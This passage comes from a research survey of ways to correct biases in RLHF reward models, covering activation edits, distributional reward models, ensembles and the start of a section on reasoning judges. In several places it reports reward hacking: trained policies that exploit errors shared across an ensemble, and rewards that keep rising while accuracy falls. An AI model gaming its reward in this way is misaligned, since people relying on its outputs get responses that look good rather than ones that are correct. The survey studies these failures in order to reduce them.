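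The edits also generally reduced the average difference in reward between the better and the worse response. Fein and colleagues interpret this as the edits removing spurious signals that had exaggerated some scores. The reduction could equally come from losing part of the quality signal, as in the worked example, where the credit for quality fell from 1 to 0.4. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, smaller differences in reward act like a larger β.

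The most encouraging result came from an edit that removed a general bias against hedging. After the edit, each of the five models scored the direct version higher on questions where the model could identify the correct answer, and the hedged version higher where it could not.

The best edit strength, α, varies between models. In the audit's test of confidence labels, α = 1 raised the correlation between a model's preferred label and its ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. With α = 0.5, the correlation stayed at 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. With α = 1.5, it was below 0.06 for all five models. Finding the right strength required questions with known answers.

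### Why sycophancy resisted the edit

Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models reject users' wrong suggestions without making them less likely to accept correct ones or causing other losses. They conclude that the hidden state represents agreement with the user along the same direction as useful signals.

The table of four responses shows how this happens if the second number stands for agreement instead of length. When the user suggests a wrong answer, the reward model compares a correct answer that disagrees, (2, 1), with a wrong answer that agrees, (1, 4). When the user is right, it compares a correct answer that agrees, (2, 4), with a wrong answer that disagrees, (1, 1). Removing a pure agreement direction, (0, 1), leaves the correct answer with the higher score in both cases. Removing the mixed direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives the higher score to the answer that disagrees with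 the user, even when the user is right.

The choice of questions makes this explanation more convincing. On every question in the test, the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion from the user, and so without any bonus for agreement. Removing only that bonus should have left the correct answer first when the user was right, so the edit must have removed something else as well.

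Agreement and correctness could easily become mixed during training. People who suggest an answer are often right, so responses that agree with them are often correct. A better set of contrasting examples, such as one with equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, might separate the two. But if the reward model uses one direction for both, a single linear edit can't separate them, whatever examples are chosen.

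### Replacing neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to the model's internal calculations. They chose five features that a program can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the prompt. For each feature, they looked for the neurons whose activations correlate with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace the activations of these neurons with their median values over a set of 500 examples. If m\* stands for the medians, the comparison becomes

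corrected difference = r(A, m\*) − r(B, m\*)

The correction is meant to estimate how the two responses would compare if they had the same length, amount of bold type and so on. The estimate is accurate only if the chosen neurons respond to the five features and little else. Correcting a neuron that responds to both length and completeness would remove both signals.

The correction reversed the ranking of the two answers about autumn leaves. The plain, correct answer scored −3.0625 after the correction, and the elaborate one with the invented hormone scored −3.1250. The correction had little effect across whole benchmarks. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.68% to 86.80%, or about three more correct choices among roughly 2,500 pairs. The length penalty raised it to 89.67% and the regression to 90.08%.

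The method reduced accuracy in two cases. On pairs where the better response had fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy fell by 0.7 points for FsfairX and 1.1 for GRM, even though paragraph breaks were one of the five features it targeted. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the edits for different features may interfere with each other. On RM-Bench's hard split, FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%, although GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6%.

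Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-offs of the other corrections. For FsfairX, this is mainly because the method changes very little. The gap between the easy and hard splits, which measures the bias, was 38.6 points before the correction and 39.9 after. The settings search selected about 1,900 neurons for FsfairX and 21,000 for GRM, which may explain why the effect on FsfairX was so weak.

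### Switching off sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem by converting a hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. *SteerRM* uses autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of the six reward models in its main test.

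The method starts with 500 pairs of responses that have the same wording, one with Markdown formatting and one without. For every feature, it calculates how much stronger the feature is in the formatted version and how much that difference varies between pairs. It selects the ten features with a large and steady difference, sets them to zero, and translates the list back into a hidden state:

h_new = D(z with the selected features set to zero), where z = E(h)

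E is the encoder that produces the list of features, and D is the decoder that reverses the translation.

Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split rose by an average of 7.3 points across the six models (range 3.4 to 10.3). It fell by 5.1 points on the easy split and 1.0 on the normal split, so the overall gain was about half a point. The correction was partial, since a full one would bring the easy and hard splits to the normal split's accuracy, and the average gap between them shrank only from 42 points to 30. The edit targets only Markdown, but length corrections also have a large effect on RM-Bench, which suggests that the benchmark's styles differ in length too.

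*SteerRM* also tests a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states at each layer. Overall accuracy dropped to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. This result doesn't support the paper's general conclusion that sparse features are a prerequisite for effective debiasing, because the simpler edit subtracts the same full vector from every response, even one with no formatting. The projection that Fein and colleagues use removes only as much of a direction as each response contains, and it kept accuracy within a point of the original without sparse features.

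Sparse features also introduce error, because translating a hidden state into features and back is imprecise. At the layers that *SteerRM* edits, this translation alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. Much of the change may cancel out when the model compares two responses, but it is large compared with the reward differences that decide many comparisons.

The most useful evidence on overcorrection comes from an experiment in which features found in one Skywork reward model were switched off in five other reward models.

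| Reward model | Features from | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | no edit | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% | 70.5% |
| URM | URM itself | 78.3% | 73.0% | 61.0% | 70.8% |
| URM | Skywork | 72.7% | 72.6% | 67.9% | 71.1% |
| Tulu | no edit | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| Tulu | Tulu itself | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |
| Tulu | Skywork | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 60.0% |

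The borrowed features worked better for URM than its own and almost equalised its results on the three splits. For Tulu, they caused both forms of overcorrection. The easy split fell below the hard one, so the bias had reversed, and the normal split lost 10 points, so the model had become worse at judging content. The same edit raised Tulu's hard split by 28 points, the largest gain in the table, so it would appear to be the most successful edit if the hard split were the only measure.

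In both *SteerRM* and the work of Shinoda and colleagues, most of the signals for surface features were in the early layers of the network. Formatting marks are visible in the text itself, so a network needs little processing to detect them. Sycophancy depends on the meaning of both the prompt and the response, so there is less reason to expect such a convenient set of features for it. *SteerRM* tested only one other attribute, polite phrases, which are also easy to detect. Adding them to the worse responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the edit raised it to 66.0%.

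### Choosing among several edits

The reward model that needs correcting may have several biases, and a developer may not know which of them matters for a new set of prompts. Liu and colleagues prepare edits for seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They train a sparse autoencoder of their own, in which one feature tracks each attribute. They then measure how the hidden state varies with that feature across ordinary responses, which gives a direction C, and change the reward weights:

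w_new = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

This correction gives the same scores as Fein and colleagues' projection if C points in the same direction as p and λ equals α. The methods differ in how they find the direction and choose the strength. Liu and colleagues measure C on ordinary responses, in which longer answers may also be better, so their directions are more likely to reflect quality as well as bias. They reduce the resulting damage by limiting the loss of accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs.

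For a new dataset, the method ranks the seven edits by how closely the reward follows the attribute in the new responses and how much the edit would change their scores. The ranking doesn't require information about which responses are better. One version applies only the top edit, and another combines several.

The combined version raised the average accuracy of five reward models on three benchmarks:

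| Benchmark | Original | Retrained on extra data | Combined edits | Gain from edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard split | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

The edits compare impressively with retraining, given that they change only the last layer. On JudgeBiasBench, though, retraining did better for two of the five reward models.

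The larger problem is that high scores on Arena-StyleConflict and RM-Bench's hard split can't distinguish a model without a bias from one with the opposite bias. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and people preferred the shorter one, so a program that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. A program that always chose the plainer response would also score 100% on RM-Bench's hard split. For FsfairX, the regression gained far more on the hard split, but overall accuracy didn't improve at all.

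Some edits may overshoot. An edit of strength λ = 1 removes all of the model's dependence on a direction, and a higher strength reverses that dependence. On Arena-StyleConflict, single edits gained 15.7 points when their strengths were chosen individually, 12.6 when every strength was 1, and 2.7 when every strength was 0.5. This pattern would make sense if some of the chosen strengths were above 1. The limit on lost accuracy makes a severe reversal unlikely, but results on the easy and normal splits would test for this more directly.

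### What the methods need to know in advance

All of these corrections require someone to name the attribute first. They also differ in how much data they need.

| Correction | Attributes | Data used to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | length | none, if the developer copies α from earlier work |
| Regression (Huang and colleagues) | anything a program can count | the scores of the responses to be corrected |
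| Projection (Fein and colleagues) | one for each direction | contrasting responses, with known answers to check the strength |
| Neuron replacement (Shinoda and colleagues) | five text features | 500 labelled pairs from RewardBench |
| Sparse features (*SteerRM*) | Markdown formatting | 500 generated pairs without preference labels |
| Combined edits (Liu and colleagues) | seven attributes | 66,850 labelled pairs |

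Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need the target bias in advance, as they say, but only if one of the seven edits on its list was made for that bias. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B, one of the same five reward models, also gives extra points for mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about, and no edit on the list was made for that bias. The tests on JudgeBiasBench also made selecting edits easier than it would be in practice. The benchmark sorts its pairs into seven groups by type of bias, and the method chose its edits separately for each group, whereas prompts from real users come unsorted.

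Shinoda et al. and Liu et al. both use preference labels to set the strength of an edit, so bias in the labels can weaken the correction. Shinoda et al. also tuned their settings on part of RewardBench and tested them on the rest, so RM-Bench is a fairer test of how the method performs on other data.

Almost all of these results come from the teams that developed the methods, and each team chose different reward models, so the gains can't be ranked against each other. A useful exception is Shinoda and colleagues' tests of the regression, which revealed a trade-off hidden by the averages in the original paper. As developers of a competing method, they had some incentive to find fault, but they also reported that the regression beat their own neuron method on overall accuracy for GRM.

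### When a correction shifts the problem to another attribute

A correction that removes one bias exactly can still lead to worse choices. Suppose a reward model adds 1.5 points for length and 1.0 for a confident tone, and it compares a long, hedged, correct answer with a short, confident, wrong one. The correct answer earns 0.4 points more for quality, so it wins 1.9 to 1.0. Once the length bias is removed, it loses 0.4 to 1.0. The two biases had partly offset each other, and without the length bias, the tone bias outweighs the difference in quality.

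Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They show that, on the data used to estimate the length term, subtracting it sets the reward's reliance on length to zero and leaves its reliance on every other listed attribute unchanged, so the reward model doesn't favor confidence more than before. But the correction changes which responses get the highest reward. A policy trained with the corrected reward can no longer gain points from length, so training pushes it toward other ways of gaining them.

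They classify corrections by comparing the policy that would result from the original reward with the one that would result from the corrected reward:

| True quality of the policy's responses | Other unwanted attributes stay the same | Other unwanted attributes change |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | no effect | bias substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful bias substitution |

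None of the benchmark tests applies a standard this strict. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark's creators knew the true quality of every response. This is because a trained policy writes new responses, and two corrected reward models can agree on every response in a benchmark but disagree on the new ones. A good benchmark result therefore can't rule out substitution, though the proof does not show that substitution is common.

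The direct evidence of side effects comes from training a policy with a length penalty, which made its answers shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Results on fixed benchmarks give only hints of similar effects. For example, Shinoda and colleagues found that accuracy fell for paragraph breaks when they corrected five features at once.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias instead of moving it or overcorrecting. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the projection, so the criticism also applies to their own work. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two policies, through best-of-N or training, and reporting how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness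 change along with the benchmark score.

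## Distributional reward models and ensembles

Length penalties and activation edits correct only attributes that someone has named in advance. Distributional reward models and ensembles instead produce several scores for each response, so a developer can distrust a response whose scores differ widely without first identifying the attribute responsible. Whether this removes a bias depends on why the scores differ.

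### What a single score leaves out

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives two answers the same score whether annotators are evenly split between them or find them equally good. In the first case, either answer will disappoint half the users, and in the second, nobody minds which one they get.

With three or more responses, hidden disagreement can also change which one scores highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that, given unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often, Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another.

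Suppose 60% of annotators like a brief answer best, then a detailed one, then a rambling one. The other 40% like the detailed answer best, then the rambling one, then the brief one. The brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count is 0.60. The detailed answer wins only 40% of the time against the brief one but always beats the rambling one, so its count is 0.70. The reward model scores the detailed answer highest, although most annotators prefer the brief one. Without the rambling answer in the data, the brief answer would have scored highest.

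Annotators can exploit this. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's count would fall to 0.40 and their favourite would win.

The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences, such as those of the offended 10% in Shirali and colleagues' example. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even if mentioning it does more good on average.

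### Three kinds of spread

If an answer receives scores of 1 and 5, the gap may reflect disagreement between two people who hold stable, opposite views of it. It may also be noise, if one person gave both scores on different days, or model uncertainty, if the scores come from two reward models that had too little data on answers of this kind. More data reduces model uncertainty but not disagreement or noise.

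Asking the same person twice helps to separate noise from disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If one person's two answers to a yes-or-no question differ 25% of the time, two people with the same view and the same amount of noise will also differ 25% of the time. If two people differ 40% of the time, the extra 15 points reflect stable disagreement.

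A bias that all annotators share does not affect the spread of their scores. If every annotator adds 1.5 points for length, all the scores for a long answer rise by 1.5 and the differences between them stay the same.

### Learning a distribution from comparisons

A simple distributional reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the response's value to a randomly chosen annotator follows a bell curve with that mean and spread. When an annotator prefers A to B, the loss is

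loss = −log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The fraction expresses the difference in means in units of the combined spread, and Φ turns it into the probability that A is worth more than B to the annotator.

If A's mean is 1.0 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will choose A. With standard deviations of 2, the prediction drops to 64%. If annotators actually choose A 64% of the time, the wider distributions give a lower average loss, so training can widen the spread where votes are split. But a difference in means of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5 also predicts 64%. The model can distinguish these cases only by how each response compares with many others, and the limits on estimating disagreement from anonymous labels still apply.

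A second, categorical version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A's predicted chance of winning is the chance that a draw from A's distribution exceeds a draw from B's, counting ties as half a win. Unlike a bell curve, a categorical distribution can put half its probability at the bottom of the scale and half at the top. Both versions combine disagreement with noise, and Siththaranjan and colleagues state that neither is meant to measure uncertainty from limited data.

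They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include which criterion they had used. In the mean-and-variance version, the response explained 89% of the variation in value when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both. The method had therefore detected that its input lacked information that affected the ratings.

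They then used jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They tested the distributional models with both the mean and the 1% quantile as the score. The 1% quantile is the value that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below.

| Reward model | Scored by | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
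|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Classes | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Classes | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring by the low quantile, which lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points compared with the standard model. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by the mean.

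For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. An answer with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 therefore scores −0.83, while a less controversial answer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.53 and ranks higher. Scoring by this quantile works well against jailbreaks, because a harmful answer appeals to raters who judge helpfulness but not to those who judge harmlessness. It does not correct a length bonus that all raters share, because the bonus raises every quantile by the same amount.

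Scoring answers by a low quantile also gives the most dissatisfied people the most influence. That could protect the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, but it could equally suppress a useful answer that a small group strongly dislikes.

### Learning from ratings and repeated votes

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used ratings instead of comparisons. His model predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. It learns each quantile by penalizing predictions that are too high and too low at different rates. For the 5% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 per point when the prediction is above the actual rating and 0.05 per point when it is below. The average penalty is lowest when the model predicts the value that 5% of ratings fall below.

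A second network assigns each attribute a weight based on the prompt, and the model takes the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles. This average reflects the spread within each attribute but can hide conflict between attributes. If an answer's helpfulness ratings are all 0.9, its harmlessness ratings are all 0.1 and the weights are equal, every combined quantile is 0.5, which looks like universal agreement that the answer is mediocre.

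Dorka focused on randomness in the ratings that more data would not remove, and left training on conflicting ratings of the same response to future work. The spread in his model therefore reflects how ratings vary among responses with similar hidden states. This variation comes from disagreement, noise, and any differences in quality that the hidden state does not capture.

Dorka's model scored 91.2% on RewardBench, compared with 90.8% for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single scores. To address length bias, Dorka borrowed a separate penalty from ArmoRM that weakens the link between verbosity and the other attributes, rather than relying on the distributional predictions alone.

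*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) uses two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these divergent pairs and found that differences in verbosity contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%. Much of the disagreement that reward-model training treats as noise therefore reflects differences in taste.

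The mean-and-variance model learns from the strength of each preference. It treats a difference in value of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. If two answers have equal means and the difference in their value has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one answer or the other. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split in both cases. The fixed thresholds also set the scale, so multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number now changes the predictions.

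Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model could tell pairs with diverging preferences from pairs with high agreement. In the table, detection is the probability that a model rates a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
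|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

For the Bradley-Terry model, the test treated a small score difference as a sign of disagreement. This did slightly worse than guessing, so a narrow margin does not reveal a controversial pair. The distributional models did better, but even the best ranked a diverging pair below a high-agreement one about a third of the time. The 2023 loss also predicted people's preferences much less accurately than it had in its developers' own tests.

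### The diffusion reward model

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, late September 2026) presents a more flexible method adapted from diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. During training, the program adds random noise to a known rating, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy rating and the response's hidden state. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

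To score a response, the network starts from a random number and removes the predicted noise in ten steps to produce one possible reward. It repeats this process to get 32 rewards, and their mean serves as the ordinary score. The method doesn't assume a particular shape for the reward distribution, so the rewards can form several separate peaks. More samples give a more precise estimate of the distribution the network has learned, but they don't show whether that distribution is correct.

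Wang and colleagues compared the samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which range from 0 to 4. Their strongest baseline predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response.

| Attribute | Measure of distance (lower is better) | Diffusion model | Same distribution for every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
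| Helpfulness | L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness | L1 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the probability of each rating without accounting for how far apart the ratings are. For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer than the baseline to people's ratings on all three measures, but for correctness the baseline was closer on two of the three. A distance of 0.8 points is large on a five-point scale, although some of it is unavoidable because only three to five people rated each response.

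The diffusion model also produced separated peaks more often where people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. Despite this clear trend, separated peaks are only weak evidence that people disagreed about any single response. Ratings differed by two or more points for 43% of all responses in the dataset and, calculated from the rates above, for about 53% of the responses with separated peaks.

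Some of the extra peaks may come from the sampling procedure, which multiplies the text's influence on each step by seven. The samples therefore do not exactly follow the distribution the network learned.

The model describes disagreement better, but it is no less sensitive to style. It replaces the single-score output of FsfairX with a diffusion network that reads the same frozen hidden state. This lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 71.7% to 68.8%, although the average over all the benchmarks rose from 64.3% to 66.2%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may inherit biases from its training data and may give high scores to persuasive but false answers.

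### When the members of an ensemble disagree

An ensemble can measure model uncertainty because it consists of several reward models whose training differed. Suppose all three members of an ensemble give a short correct answer a score of 1.0. The table shows two sets of scores they might give a competing long wrong answer, and four ways to combine the scores.

| Scores for the long answer | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
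|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.32 |

In the first set, one member makes a large mistake, so the mean accepts the long answer while the other three rules reject it. In the second set, all three members make a similar mistake, so every rule accepts the long answer. The smaller spread even makes this answer look more trustworthy.

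Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each member's error into a part that all members share and a part that differs. If the long answer deserves a score of 0.5, the errors in the first set are 1.6, 0.2 and 0.3, so the shared error is 0.7 and the differences are 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. In the second set, the shared error is 0.9 and the differences are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The spread depends only on the differences, while the error of the mean score is the shared part.

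It is provably impossible to determine the error that ensemble members share from their scores alone. Suppose their scores for a long answer average 1.4. If the answer deserves 1.4, the members share no error. If it deserves a different score, they do, but the scores are the same in both cases. Ferrara and colleagues found the same ambiguity among annotators, whose average bias cannot be determined from their votes.

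The cautious rules can also be wrong. If the correct score for the long answer in the first set is 1.2, the members' errors cancel in the mean, but taking the minimum rejects the better answer.

Adding members helps only if their errors differ. When the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab show that J members reduce the variance of the mean's error as much as

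J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members would. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

### Five pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested these ideas at scale in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each of these pretrained models. They compared ensembles of five reward models, each from a different pretraining run, with ensembles of five from the same run.

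These reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time, at every size.

On a Reddit summarisation task, best-of-N with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A language model that had not seen the preference data also rated the ensembles higher, but during reinforcement learning it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

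The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule for combining scores, and the minimum did worse than the alternatives. The minimum also needs members' scores to be comparable, but Bradley-Terry training does not fix each member's zero point. If one member's scores are all 3 points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

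The ensembles failed where all the members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning, about half of a helpful assistant's answers were in list format. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more text from the original post, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes.

The annotators do not seem to have caused the preference for lists. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses. The ensemble members had apparently learned to extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They had the same architecture and were pretrained on text from the same collection, so they could share an error that was not visible in the labels.

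### Cheaper and more diverse ensembles

Running five complete reward models takes about five times the computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several ways to reduce this. One is to share a single network and train only several small output layers. Another is to give each ensemble member a small set of additional weights, known as LoRA adapters. In a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, these adapters were more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers.

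*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes the first approach. It trains ten output layers, each with 2,048 adjustable weights, on one frozen Gemma model and uses the variance of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. All ten take the same hidden state as input, so if that state lacks the information needed to recognise an invented plant hormone, none of them can recognise it. The variance may reflect little more than the randomness of training the output layers.

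Weight averaging combines the members' weights into one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. If the members are output layers that share a hidden state h, the combined model's score is exactly the mean of theirs, because (w₁ · h + w₂ · h)/2 = ((w₁ + w₂)/2) · h. The combined model gives only one score, so it can't reveal disagreement among the members. Eisenstein and colleagues note that later work on weight averaging used only members from the same pretraining run, which are the most likely to share errors.

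Building an ensemble's reward models from different base models should make their errors less alike. Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama suggests that this could also balance some of the values that reward models inherit from their base models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests such a mixture on school mathematics. A Qwen model wrote solutions, and four language models from different developers, including the same Qwen model, judged them. The reward was the log probability that each judge gave to the word "Yes", averaged across the judges.

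The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had evidently found solutions that scored well with the judges as a group, even though averaging logarithms already gives each judge something close to a veto. For example, a solution that three judges rate at 90% and the fourth at 0.1% scores lower than one that all four rate at 20%. These judges were language models answering a question, not trained reward models, so the result doesn't rule out a better outcome with reward models from several families.

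An ensemble can also represent disagreement among people if its members learn to reproduce it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight reward models from the same Llama model, adding them one at a time to an ensemble, each chosen to reduce the remaining gap between the ensemble's votes and people's. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer, about 70% of the ensemble's votes should go to it. The ensemble matched annotators' vote shares better than any single model that always picks one winner could, and most of the improvement came from the first six members. A wide spread in this ensemble's votes represents disagreement among people rather than uncertainty in the reward model.

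| Method | Disagreement among people | Noise in the labels | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, or classes | yes | yes, mixed with disagreement | no |
| Quantile regression | yes, if similar responses get different ratings | yes, mixed with disagreement | not separately |
| Diffusion | yes, partly | yes, mixed with disagreement | no |
| Ensemble trained on the same labels | no | only indirectly | partly |
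| Ensemble fitted to vote shares | yes | yes, mixed with disagreement | no |

### Evidence that spread can reveal more

Some results seem to contradict the claim that spread misses shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the average of an ensemble converges as members are added, and uses this to explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. But the theorem treats the members as independent approximations of the true reward. The average of independent draws converges to the mean of their distribution. If every member learns from annotators who favour length, that mean already includes the length bonus, and adding members only makes the estimate of it more precise.

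A 2023 study by Coste and others, which Eisenstein and colleagues discuss, also reached a more optimistic conclusion about ensembles, but it used synthetic labels instead of human ones. When a simulated true reward produces the labels, the ensemble's members have no shared human bias to learn, so the problem is easier.

A stronger counterargument is that people rarely share a bias to the same degree. Suppose half of the annotators add 0.5 for bullet points and half add 1.5. The average bonus is 1.0, and the standard deviation is 0.5. A reward model that had learned this distribution would predict a wider spread of scores for bulleted answers, and scoring them at two standard deviations below the mean would remove the whole bonus. The finding that annotators often disagree about verbosity makes this plausible for length too. But if the two groups added 0.9 and 1.1, the same rule would remove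 only 0.2 of the same average bonus, because the size of the correction depends on how much annotators differ, not on how biased they are.

Spread can also help identify some wrong choices. Wang and colleagues used their diffusion model to pick answers to difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, then discarded the 30% of decisions with the most uncertainty. Accuracy was 44.7% on all decisions and 48.3% on those that remained. The gains on most other tests were similar or larger, but this method doesn't remove wrong decisions with low uncertainty. Ranking all the answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations improved results by at most 0.4 points.

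Eisenstein and colleagues suggest measuring how far a response is from the training data instead of how much the ensemble's members disagree. This could have flagged the assistant's lists, since lists were rare in the preference data. It would not flag an ordinary long answer if the data contained many like it.

Measuring a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a held-out judge. Afrin and Shihab show that, with only one such judge, its random mistakes cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the members. If the ensemble's error has a variance of 0.2 and the judge's error has a variance of 0.3, the ensemble's error variance appears to be 0.5. Comparing the ensemble with two outside measures removes this excess, provided that the errors of all three are unrelated. An exact check of the answer and a held-out judge are more likely to meet that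 condition than two similar language models.

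## Reward models that reason before they score

A generative reward model, which researchers often call a judge, is a language model that writes an analysis of the responses and then a verdict. The verdict is either a score for each response or a choice of the better one. Working through a calculation might reveal a mistake that an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a single score, misses.

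Language models generate text partly at random, so running a judge twice can produce two different analyses and verdicts. Developers can therefore use extra computation for longer reasoning or for more verdicts, and the two methods correct different kinds of error.

### How DeepSeek's reward model works

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek built on Google's Gemma 2 27B. The model reads a prompt and its responses, writes criteria ("principles") that suit the prompt, and criticises each response against them. It then scores each response from 1 to 10.

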